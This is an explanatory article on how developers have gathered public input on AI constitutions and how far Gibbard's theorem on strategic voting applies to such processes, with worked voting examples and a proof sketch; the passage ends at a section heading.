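# Strategic voting when the public chooses an AI system's principles: how far Gibbard's theorem applies

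## How the public is asked to choose an AI system's principles

An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer trains a large language model to follow. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The principles cover topics such as honesty, politeness, political balance and what the model should refuse to do. Developers' employees write most of these documents, but since 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI have experimented with public input processes, in which people outside the company propose, discuss, rate or vote on the principles.

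A public input process turns many people's views into one text, much as an election turns many ballots into one winner. In both, a participant can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her views. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that almost every procedure with three or more possible results has this problem. How much it matters for an AI constitution depends on what the developer asks the public to do and how it uses the answers.

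### How a constitution shapes a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a vast body of human writing, and then fine-tunes it, which means training it further to answer in a desired way. In one common kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare pairs of answers by a standard that nobody writes down, and the training rewards the model for producing the kind of answers they prefer.

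In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an alternative called Constitutional AI. The model first answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an AI model picks between them according to a principle phrased as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly." These picks replace the human raters' judgments about harm, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give the sort of answer that gets picked.

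So each principle is one of many influences on the model during training, and the finished model does not consult a list of principles before it replies. The wording of the principles still matters. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to draft constitutions, describes a study by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a fairly harmless assistant, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour.

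The public can also read and dispute a written constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as an advantage over human feedback, because outsiders can make little sense of the unexplained choices of thousands of crowdworkers.

For now, mostly company insiders write AI systems' principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list five people at Anthropic, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and they thank outside reviewers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside names in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final version.

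### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, ran Collective Constitutional AI, the best-documented attempt to put a constitution to a public vote. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe each step in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe the process produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

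The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools did not let them match on race. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

Participants used a web app built around Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The instructions explained that the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements as examples for newcomers, seven of them modelled on principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. They tried to cover a range of outlooks, including that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that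 it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful or offensive. Participants could vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on each statement. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 statements, so moderation rather than voting eliminated about three in four. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant material, and statements too badly phrased to understand. Where they could, they repaired a statement instead of deleting it, for example by expanding "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. They classed as irrelevant some statements that some people might consider relevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no change to a constitution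 could give the model the means to report anything. Most participants did not see all 275 remaining statements. If all 1,002 participants had voted on every one, they would have cast about 275,000 votes, roughly seven times the actual number.

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, a score that is high only if every group tends to agree. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they also had 95 ideas, largely because a document of similar length and density seemed safest to use with an unmodified training procedure. The cutoff score was 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1, just above the median of 0.70. A different target would have produced a different constitution from the same votes, and Huang and colleagues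 acknowledge that no "true" reference point existed.

Three researchers independently merged the winning statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not gain weight merely because several people had thought of it, and settled their differences by consensus. They then rewrote each statement as an instruction for choosing between answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They gave every principle equal weight, although they concede that people probably cared about some far more than others. They left the model to work out what to do when two principles conflict.

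Anthropic then trained two otherwise identical models, one with the public's constitution and one with its own. The two documents shared roughly half their concepts. The public's version emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour.

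| What the researchers tested | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge and language (MMLU, % correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K, % correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ) | less biased in all nine categories | more biased in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness, by human raters (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |

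The fall in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. Neither model leaned further than the other towards any American political camp. The public's model resembled every camp slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to its more frequent refusals to give a political opinion. It was more forthcoming on questions of evidence. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus at length, while the other model declined to answer. Human raters also scored the models on harm, and the scores differed by 22 Elo points (Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess), a gap that only just reached statistical significance. The paper labels that score "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its results table, so it is hard to tell which model did better.

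All of this comes from a single run with a single sample. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and according to *C3AI* (February 2025), nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any one principle. A participant whose statement made the final list could not know how much, if at all, it would change the chatbot.

The vote did not bind Anthropic. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's policy summary from December 2023, describes a new model trained for the experiment, while customers used a Claude whose constitution Anthropic had written. Anthropic did choose to add one principle from this research, on disability rights, as its model card for Claude 3 reported in March 2024.

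### What developers have asked since

In the processes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported since then, the public's answers are less directly connected to the finished text. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to consider much broader public input on its Model Spec, and mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August it published the results of an exercise with about as many people.

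OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and explained the rankings. They did not vote on clauses of the Model Spec or read the whole document. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the 80% figure depends in part on which model does the ranking, since the Spec leaves a good deal open to interpretation.

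Researchers studied the gaps and drafted changes to the Spec that might close them. In parallel, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that raised its agreement with the participants' rankings. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the drafts matched what they had meant. The rankings were advisory, and the drafts went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product plans and dangers that the rankings could not reveal, such as mass manipulation. They adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI had also decided that a proposal should be less likely to succeed the higher the authority of the rule it would change. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the news site LLMBase, reports that OpenAI clarified its wording on political content but declined to allow tailored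 political content or erotica, although participants had favoured both.

OpenAI still uses this arrangement. In its March 2026 account, it credits public feedback with many changes to the Spec, but lists it as one input among several, alongside problems that staff notice, new products and changes in safety policy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of 29 October 2026, reorganises the document around five core values.

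Anthropic has moved further from the kind of list that the 2023 participants helped to write. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that the company was giving up training on a simple list of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the replacement as a holistic document that sets out the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Willison measured it at over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). Separate agree-or-disagree votes can produce a list of ninety-five ideas, but it is much less clear how a thousand people would vote on a long argument whose parts depend on one another.

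Two exercises in 2026 gathered opinions without a vote. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports a March study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI, and Anthropic (2026) adds in its Public Benefit Report that these users were in 159 countries. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May, describes Anthropic's discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion, about how a mentor can serve as an external conscience, led the company to give Claude a tool that returns a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly in some experiments. Anthropic hopes that such conversations "might inform" the constitution, but neither exercise bound the company to anything. Anthropic states in *Claude's Constitution* that the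 document is the final authority on its vision for Claude, and the company decides what goes into it.

### The case for and against public authorship

Supporters of a larger public role argue that too few people make the decision now. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and argues that people who depend on the schools, employers and agencies adopting AI deserve a voice. She notes that OpenAI has also called for democratic processes to make key decisions about the technology. Some people whom developers consult also have doubts about leaving these decisions to the companies. An ethicist who took part in Anthropic's conversations told Scientific American that "the power is kind of outstripping their in-house wisdom."

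Huang and colleagues add an argument about fairness, taken from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. People will go on disagreeing about which principles are right, but they may accept principles they dislike if the process that produced them gave no one an arbitrary advantage. The argument weakens if participants who understand the scoring can gain more from the process than those who simply answer the questions.

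There is also popular demand for a public role, though its strength is uncertain. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered US voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI development. The same voters placed AI last among 13 issues they cared about. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate and a target of the AI industry, commissioned the poll.

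*Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that the public's model performed at least as well as Anthropic's, which suggests that a participatory approach need not reduce quality. But it also argues that the process amounted to a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose governed everyone. The scoring method partly addresses this concern, because a statement scored badly if one of the two opinion groups rejected it. The method doesn't give the same protection to a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group.

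Other objections concern the limits of short surveys. OpenAI's participants judged answers in isolation, so someone could approve of erotica without weighing it against children's safety. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with principles, since people may agree on one in the abstract but disagree about how a chatbot should apply it. They are also wary of generalizing from 1,002 participants to the American public, let alone to users elsewhere.

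Making the result of a public vote binding would raise a legal difficulty in the United States. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, regards AI constitutions as the most effective place to influence a model's values, and warns that regulating their contents runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A law that forced a company to adopt the text chosen by a public vote would presumably meet the same obstacle, though a company could still bind itself voluntarily.

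### Sincere and strategic ballots

Nine friends are choosing a restaurant by a show of hands. Four want burgers and three want Thai food. The other two prefer Ethiopian, then Thai, then burgers. If everyone votes for their favourite, burgers win with four votes. If the two who prefer Ethiopian vote for Thai instead, Thai wins five to four, and they get a meal they like better than burgers.

If the voters who liked Ethiopian food best had raised their hands for it, they would have cast sincere ballots, which report a voter's own view of the options as the ballot asks for it. Instead they cast strategic ballots, which a voter chooses for their effect on the result. Few people would blame them, but anyone who read the count as a survey of tastes would think that five of the nine like Thai food best, when only three do.

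People voting on an AI's principles can also vote strategically. The 2023 process limited the list to 95 ideas, so statements competed for places. Suppose a participant cares strongly about free speech and mildly favours a friendly tone. If she voted sincerely, she would mark "Agree" on both. But if she suspects that the free-speech statement is near the cutoff, she may do better to mark "Disagree" on friendliness, because each rival that drops out of the top 95 makes room for another statement. The organisers would then wrongly count her as opposed to a friendly tone.

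Gibbard's theorem concerns game forms, which are procedures that turn everyone's actions into one outcome. The processes that developers have run fit that description unevenly. Moderators removed some statements, editors merged and reworded the rest, and at OpenAI a committee could reject what the participants wanted. One has to decide who counts as a participant and what counts as the outcome before applying the theorem.

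People may not vote sincerely when the result will govern them. The theorem shows that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but not how often people notice or use them, which may well depend on the stakes. The friends in the example have to eat whichever dinner wins. The 1,002 Americans of 2023 were writing rules for an experimental model, and OpenAI's participants were giving advice that the company could ignore, so neither group had much to gain by answering insincerely. Even if they all answered sincerely, that would be weak evidence that people would do the same in a vote that fixed how the assistant on everybody's phone behaves.

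## What Gibbard proved

People suspected that voters could manipulate any election long before anyone proved it. In 1770 Jean-Charles de Borda proposed to the French Academy of Sciences that voters rank the candidates and that each rank earn a number of points. Condorcet and other critics objected that a voter could gain by misreporting her ranking. *In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) reports that Borda answered, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." According to *Allan Gibbard*, Vlek's (2009) lecture slides on the theorem, by 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson thought it unlikely that any voting procedure was immune to manipulation, but they could prove this only for a limited class that they called majority games.

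Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for every procedure that leaves nothing to chance, apart from some trivial ones. His theorem is this:

> If a deterministic game form has at least three possible outcomes and gives every player a dominant strategy whatever that player's preferences, it is dictatorial.

If three or more results are possible and nobody is a dictator, at least one player, for at least one set of preferences, has no action that is best whatever the others do. To choose well, she has to guess what they will do.

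### The terms

A game form has three ingredients: a set X of possible outcomes, a number n of players, and for each player i a set Sᵢ of actions, which Gibbard calls strategies. The game form itself is a function

g : S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → X

that assigns one outcome to every combination of actions. If nine people vote on how an AI model should handle medical questions, X contains the rules they might end up with, each Sᵢ contains the ballots that voter i may cast, and g is the method of counting, including the way it breaks ties. An action can also be a plan for a whole sequence of moves, such as "propose this principle, and if the moderators reject it, vote against that one." So a procedure with several rounds can still be a game form.

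Each player's preferences are represented separately from g, by an ordering P of the outcomes. For any two outcomes, the ordering records which one the player prefers, or that she is indifferent between them. It must be consistent, so if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. It does not record how strong her preferences are.

An action t is dominant for player k with ordering P if it does at least as well for k as any alternative, whatever the others do. Formally, for every combination of actions s, replacing k's action with t must give an outcome at least as good, by P, as g(s). Because ties are allowed, every action is dominant for a player whose actions never affect the outcome.

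A game form is strategyproof (Gibbard's word was "straightforward") if every player has a dominant action for every preference ordering she might hold. The action may differ from one ordering to another, but it can't depend on what she expects the others to do.

A player is a dictator if, for every outcome x in X, she has an action that produces x no matter what the others do. Suppose a committee's chair may either name the winning option or abstain, in which case the other members decide by Borda count. She is a dictator even if she abstains every time. When she abstains, the other members can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings, so the procedure has a dictator but isn't strategyproof. The theorem rules out strategyproof procedures without a dictator, but it doesn't imply that every procedure with a dictator is strategyproof.

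### Two votes on medical questions

Suppose the public must choose one of three rules for an AI assistant that receives questions about a user's health:

- A: decline to answer and tell the user to see a doctor.
- B: give general information, and suggest a doctor for anything specific.
- C: answer as specifically as the user's details allow.

Nine people vote by plurality: each names one rule, and the rule with the most votes wins. Alphabetical order breaks ties. Eight have voted, four for A and four for B. The ninth wants the assistant to be as forthcoming as possible, so she ranks C first, B second and A last. If she votes for C, A and B tie with four votes each, and A wins alphabetically. If she votes for B instead, B wins five to four, which she prefers to A winning.

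Showing that she has no dominant strategy takes a second case, because this one leaves open the possibility that B is always her best vote. If the other eight had split four and four between B and C, she should have voted for C.

| How the other eight vote | She votes A | She votes B | She votes C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 for A, 4 for B | A wins | B wins | A wins |
| 4 for B, 4 for C | B wins | B wins | C wins |

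In the earlier restaurant vote, two friends had to switch together to be sure of beating burgers, but Gibbard's theorem concerns a single voter acting alone. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give a smaller plurality example with only three voters.

An obvious remedy is approval voting, in which each voter approves as many rules as she likes and the rule with the most approvals wins. Suppose there are three voters and the same alphabetical tie-break. One voter is cautious and ranks A above B above C. She will approve A and has no reason to approve C, but it isn't clear whether she should approve B.

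Suppose one of the other two voters approves A and B, and the other approves only B. Before she votes, B has two approvals and A has one. If she approves only A, A ties with B and wins the tie-break. If she approves both, B wins with three approvals. So she must leave B out for A to win.

Now suppose the other two approve {B, C} and {C}. C has two approvals, B has one and A has none, so A cannot win. If she approves B, it ties with C and wins the alphabetical tie-break. If she approves only A, C wins, her least favorite.

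| Her ballot | The others approve {A, B} and {B} | The others approve {B, C} and {C} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A only | A wins | C wins |
| A and B | B wins | B wins |
| B only | B wins | B wins |

None of her eight possible ballots, counting the blank one, is best in both cases, because she has to leave B out to get A in one case and include B to get it in the other.

Neither of the voter's two sensible ballots is clearly a lie. With "A only" she approves her favourite, and with "A and B" she approves everything except the rule she likes least. Both fit her ranking, and approval voting doesn't specify how far down her ranking to approve. She still has to choose strategically, even though there is no single honest ballot for her to misreport. This is why Gibbard's theorem is stated in terms of dominant strategies rather than honesty.

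### The version for ranked ballots

Many textbooks teach a narrower result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers procedures that pick one winner from voters' rankings of the options. Such a procedure is a game form whose actions are rankings. A voter's honest ballot is then her true ranking, so manipulation can be defined. A voter manipulates if she gets a result she prefers by submitting a different ranking.

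Gibbard restated the result precisely in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). Any procedure that selects a single option from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, is dictatorial, or has at most two possible outcomes. A dictator here is someone who always gets her first choice among the possible outcomes.

The ranked version follows from the general one. If nobody can ever manipulate a ranked procedure, then submitting her true ranking is a dominant strategy for every voter, whatever that ranking is. The procedure is therefore strategyproof, and if it has three or more possible outcomes, then by the general theorem, it is dictatorial.

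The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the ranked version independently in his 1973 doctoral thesis, and published it in 1975 after reading Gibbard's proof. He argued by induction, starting with one voter and three options. By his theorem, when voters are never indifferent and there are three or more possible outcomes, a procedure is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial (Eichinger 2009, *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*). The committee with the abstaining chair is not a counterexample, because abstaining isn't a ranking.

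Statements of the ranked theorem differ slightly, which affects the procedures it covers. Demuynck's *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) assumes unanimity, meaning that an option wins if every voter ranks it first. Conitzer and Walsh exclude any voting rule under which some option can never win. Gibbard needs neither assumption, because he counts only outcomes that can occur. If a ballot lists five medical rules and the developer has privately decided never to accept one of them, the other two versions don't apply, but Gibbard's does because four outcomes are still possible.

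For public input processes, the more important difference is the type of ballot. Neither Anthropic's participants in 2023 nor OpenAI's in 2025 ranked the possible constitutions, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply directly. Showing that such a process invites strategic answers requires the general theorem.

### The proof, by way of Arrow's theorem

Gibbard's proof relies on an older impossibility theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow considered procedures that turn everyone's rankings into one collective ranking, where Gibbard needed only a single winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions:

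- Unrestricted domain: the procedure can handle any coherent individual preferences.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no procedure meets all four conditions. Gibbard showed how to build a collective ranking from any strategyproof game form with at least three outcomes. He proved that this ranking meets the three conditions other than non-dictatorship, so by Arrow's theorem it must have a dictator. That person is also a dictator of the original game form.

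The outline below follows Vlek's, with the gaps filled in. It covers only players who are never indifferent between two outcomes, which is enough to find the dictator.

1. *Turn the game form into a ranked vote.* Since g is strategyproof, each player has a dominant action for each ranking she might hold. Choose one for every player and every ranking. Now imagine a clerk who collects everyone's rankings and plays the corresponding actions on their behalf. Call the resulting ranked procedure v. Nobody can gain by giving the clerk a false ranking, because the true one already makes him play an action that is best whatever the others do.

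2. *Options that everyone puts on top can't lose to the rest.* Suppose every voter ranks the members of some set Z above everything else. Then v picks a member of Z. To see this, begin with any combination of actions in g that yields a member of Z, and switch the players one at a time to the actions the clerk would play. Each switch gives the player who makes it something at least as good as before, so the outcome never leaves Z.

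3. *A winner keeps winning if nothing overtakes it.* Suppose x wins under v, and one voter then changes her ranking without lifting anything from below x to above it. Could y now win instead? If she originally ranked y above x, she could have gained by submitting the new ranking dishonestly. If she ranked y below x, it is still below x, so a voter whose true ranking is the new one could gain by submitting the old one. Step 1 excludes both, so x still wins. The same holds when several voters change, one after another.

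4. *Build a collective ranking.* To compare x with y, move both to the top of every voter's ranking, keep each voter's own order between the two, and put everything else below in a fixed order. By step 2, v picks x or y. Rank the winner above the loser.

5. *Check Arrow's conditions.* The construction works for any rankings. If everyone prefers x to y, then x is at the top of every adjusted ranking, so it wins by step 2. The adjusted rankings contain no information about the voters except how each orders x and y, which gives independence. The collective comparisons must also form a genuine ranking, with no cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Suppose there were such a cycle. Move all three options to the top of everyone's ranking and let v choose. Whichever wins must also beat each of the others in a two-way contest, because moving the third option down lifts nothing above the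 winner (step 3). But in a cycle, every option loses to one of the others.

6. *Find the dictator.* By Arrow's theorem there is a voter, d, whose preferences the collective ranking always follows. Suppose d ranks x first, but y wins under v. Move x and y to the top of everyone's ranking. Nothing overtakes y, so y still wins, and the collective ranking puts y above x. That contradicts d's preference. So d's first choice always wins under v.

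7. *Return to the original game form.* In g, the other players might use actions that the clerk would never play. Suppose that d plays her action for "x first" and the others somehow produce y. Imagine that all of them rank y first, and switch them one at a time to the clerk's actions for that ranking. Each of them already has her favourite outcome, so the result stays y. But now everyone is playing as the clerk would, and v has chosen y although d ranks x first, which step 6 excludes. So d can secure x whatever the others do. The same is true of every other outcome, which makes her a dictator of g.

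Gibbard's theorem requires at least three possible outcomes because its proof uses Arrow's theorem, which has the same requirement. With only two outcomes, majority preferences can't form a cycle, and an ordinary majority vote is strategyproof, meaning that a voter can't do better than to vote for the option she prefers.

The ranked version can be proved without Arrow's theorem. Demuynck, following a 2001 proof by Sen, starts with two voters and a rule that is unanimous and strategyproof. He supposes that one voter likes a best, the other likes b best, and c wins. Raising b to second place on the first voter's ballot moves only b, so the winner must then be b or c. Both voters now prefer b to c, which rules out c, so b wins. If a is instead raised to second place on the other voter's ballot, a wins by the same reasoning. With both changes, b should still win because nothing has overtaken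 it since it won, but a should still win for the same reason. This contradiction shows that a compromise candidate who is nobody's favourite can never win. Demuynck then shows that the same voter's favourite wins every time, and extends the result to larger groups one voter at a time.

*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of results in computational economics that includes machine-checked proofs of both older theorems, Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The mathematics is therefore settled, and any disagreement has to be about what it implies for real votes.

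### What the theorem leaves open

A procedure fails to be strategyproof if even one combination of preferences and ballots leaves a voter without a safe choice. In 1977, Gibbard counted a scheme as manipulable if misreporting would benefit a voter in some "logically possible situation", however unlikely. As Vlek puts it, the theorem means only that nothing guarantees that people can't manipulate, not that they are always in a position to do so.

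Gibbard's theorem doesn't establish how often a voter can gain by voting strategically. For the plurality vote on medical questions, this is easy to calculate if we assume how the other people vote. Suppose each of the other eight picks A, B or C at random. In 630 of the 6,561 possible combinations, just under one in ten, the ninth voter would do better to vote for B than for C, her favourite. With 1,001 other voters, making the group as large as the one in 2023, the share falls to about 0.8%. Real people don't vote at random, however. If nearly everyone favours A, she has almost no chance of changing the result, but if A and B are close, she is far more likely to gain by voting for B. The figures would also differ under another voting rule.

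The theorem also does not show that voters will manipulate the result whenever they can. According to Dowding and van Hees, a successful manipulator needs to know her own preferences, everyone else's preferences and how the procedure works, which is hard in a large electorate. (A voter with a dominant strategy would not need to know the others' preferences.) Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people might not manipulate, and cites a philosophy handbook that describes such ignorance and stupidity as a normal part of human life.

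Gibbard's theorem describes opportunities for a single voter to get a better result by voting strategically, but people also vote strategically without such an opportunity. In the 2000 US presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore to keep George W. Bush out. Dowding and van Hees point out that almost certainly none of them could have changed the result alone. They were acting on probabilities, and perhaps as part of a group. Real elections may therefore have more or less strategic voting than a count of individual opportunities would suggest.

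Researchers disagree about the harm that strategic voting does. Conitzer and Walsh describe four ways it can make things worse. An option that most people like can lose because everyone expects it to do badly. Even if the right option wins, nobody learns how popular the others really were. Voters who know less cast less effective ballots. And people waste effort working out how to vote.

In the medical example, suppose C is the most popular rule, but its supporters all assume the contest is between A and B. They vote for B, and the developer concludes that hardly anyone wants specific answers. This loss of information may be a small problem in most elections, but it is a serious one for a public input process, because developers run these processes partly to find out what people think.

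Dowding and van Hees argue that democrats should not worry about manipulation, and deny that it always involves dishonesty. The ninth voter votes for B because she wants B to win, given that C can't. Similarly, someone who buys beer because she can't afford champagne hasn't lied about her tastes. They call this sincere manipulation, and show that it is the only kind possible under plurality voting. They also think that opportunities to vote strategically give people a useful reason to learn about one another and about the procedure. They see unequal information as the real problem. Their defence suits a parliament or a political party better than a survey of a thousand people who never meet, some of whom may understand the scoring formula while most do not.

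The strategic result can also be better. If the ninth voter votes for C, the assistant declines every medical question, even though five of the nine voters prefer B to A. If she votes strategically, B wins. Dowding and van Hees cite the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who found that when proposals are put to a vote one after another, everybody can end up happier if they all vote strategically than if they all vote naively.

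William Riker, another political scientist, drew the much darker conclusion that election results are arbitrary and can't represent the will of the people. He argued that since every reasonable procedure is manipulable, nobody can be sure that a given result is free of manipulation. His conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which shows only that misreporting can change the result in some cases. Deciding whether it changed a particular result takes evidence about the voters.

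### The conditions

The theorem explicitly requires that the procedure involve no chance and that at least three outcomes be possible. Its definitions also assume that players may hold any ordering of the outcomes, and that both the number of players and their preferences are fixed.

| Condition | What it requires | An example outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determinism | The same actions always lead to the same single outcome | Drawing one ballot from a hat and adopting its first choice |
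| Three outcomes | At least three results can actually occur, however many options the ballot lists | A yes-or-no vote on a single principle |
| Unrestricted domain | A player may hold any ordering of the outcomes | A group in which nobody ranks the middle option last |
| Fixed players | The function g has a set number of players, each of whom acts as one player | An online poll in which one person opens several accounts |
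| Fixed preferences | Each player has an ordering of the outcomes that the procedure doesn't change | A discussion that changes people's minds before they vote |

The theorem covers only deterministic procedures, so ties must also be broken without chance. Gibbard argued that we can't ask whether a procedure that allows ties is open to manipulation until we know how it breaks them. The theorem applies if ties are broken alphabetically, but not if they are broken by a coin toss. However, he showed in 1977 that the only procedures that use chance to escape manipulation are unattractive ones, such as drawing one ballot from a hat to decide the outcome.

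The condition on preferences is also narrow, because it covers only how a voter ranks outcomes. A voter who would feel ashamed of a misleading ballot cares about how she votes too, and she might vote sincerely even when a strategic ballot would get her an outcome she prefers.

If a procedure violates one of the conditions, the theorem no longer guarantees that somebody lacks a safe ballot, but somebody may still lack one. In the medical examples, the three rules lie on a line from cautious to forthcoming, and both voters who faced a dilemma had single-peaked preferences, meaning that they liked a rule less the further it lay from their favourite. If all voters have such preferences, some procedures without a dictator are strategyproof, such as adopting the favourite of the middle voter on the line. Plurality and approval voting are not strategyproof even then, and both voters would still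 have had to guess.

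## Which constitution-writing procedures meet the theorem's conditions

A vote on whether an AI assistant should remember its users has two possible outcomes, so Gibbard's theorem, which requires at least three, doesn't cover it. But a constitution contains many principles. If the public votes yes or no on m principles and any combination can pass, there are 2ᵐ possible constitutions: four for two principles, 1,024 for ten, and about 6 × 10⁸² for the 275 statements in Anthropic's 2023 vote. Two principles are therefore enough to meet the condition on outcomes. The other conditions are harder to check because they depend on what voters want, how the scoring works and what the developer does with the result.

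### Separate votes on each principle

Suppose the developer holds a separate majority vote on each of m principles. Together, these votes are a game form with 2ᵐ outcomes and no dictator, so some possible voter lacks a dominant strategy. But honest voting is a dominant strategy for anyone with separable preferences, meaning that her view of each principle doesn't depend on which others pass.

A voter might want the assistant to be polite whatever else the constitution contains. Her vote on politeness affects only whether that principle passes, so she can't lose by voting yes. She can decide her vote on every principle in the list this way, without guessing how anyone else will vote.

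Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, showed that if voters have separable preferences and every combination of principles must be able to win, the only strategyproof procedures are those that specify, for each principle, which groups of voters are enough to pass it. Adding supporters to such a group must never make the principle fail. Arribillaga and Massó (2017), in *Comparing Voting by Committees According to Their Manipulability*, note that if the procedure must also treat all voters alike, each principle passes when at least q people support it, where q can differ between principles. A developer could require two thirds for a principle about refusing requests and a bare majority for one about tone without giving anyone with separable preferences a reason to misreport them.

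Separability excludes most rankings. With two principles, there are 24 ways to rank the four possible constitutions without ties, and 8 of them are separable. With three principles, 384 of 40,320 are separable, which is under 1%. Real people don't pick rankings at random, so far more than 1% of voters may have separable preferences, but we can't safely assume that all of them do. In an example from Arribillaga and Massó, a professor involved in academic hiring thinks x and y are the two best candidates, but they work in the same area. She would rather hire x and a third good candidate, z, than all three, because she values diversity.

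Principles for an AI system can depend on one another more strongly than that. Suppose the public votes on two:

- Memory: the assistant remembers users between conversations.
- Deletion: users can delete what the assistant remembers.

One voter's first choice is both memory and deletion, and her second is neither. She ranks deletion without memory third, because the button would be useless, and memory without deletion last. The eight other voters have split four to four on memory. They have voted six to two for or against deletion, so she can't change that result.

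| The other eight on deletion | She votes yes on memory | She votes no on memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 for, 2 against | Both pass (her first choice) | Only deletion passes (third) |
| 2 for, 6 against | Only memory passes (last) | Neither passes (second) |

A voter who wants memory only if deletion passes should vote for memory if deletion is going to pass and against memory otherwise. She has no dominant strategy, and asking for her honest opinion of memory doesn't help, because that opinion also depends on whether deletion passes.

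Holding the deletion vote first would solve her problem with the memory vote, but she would then have to guess whether memory will pass when she votes on deletion. If her vote decides deletion, she should support it only if she expects memory to pass. The developer could instead have voters accept or reject the two principles as a package. That vote is strategyproof because it has only two outcomes, but it prevents voters from choosing just one of the principles.

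Raising the quota does not help much either. Arribillaga and Massó compare quotas by the set of preferences under which a voter could ever gain by misreporting. By that measure, all quotas above one vote and below unanimity are equally manipulable. The only less manipulable quotas are one vote, which lets a single supporter pass a principle, and unanimity, which lets a single opponent block it. Neither is practical with a thousand participants. The measure does not account for how often a voter would get the chance to manipulate, so a two-thirds rule could still do better or worse than a majority in practice.

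### Limits on the number of principles

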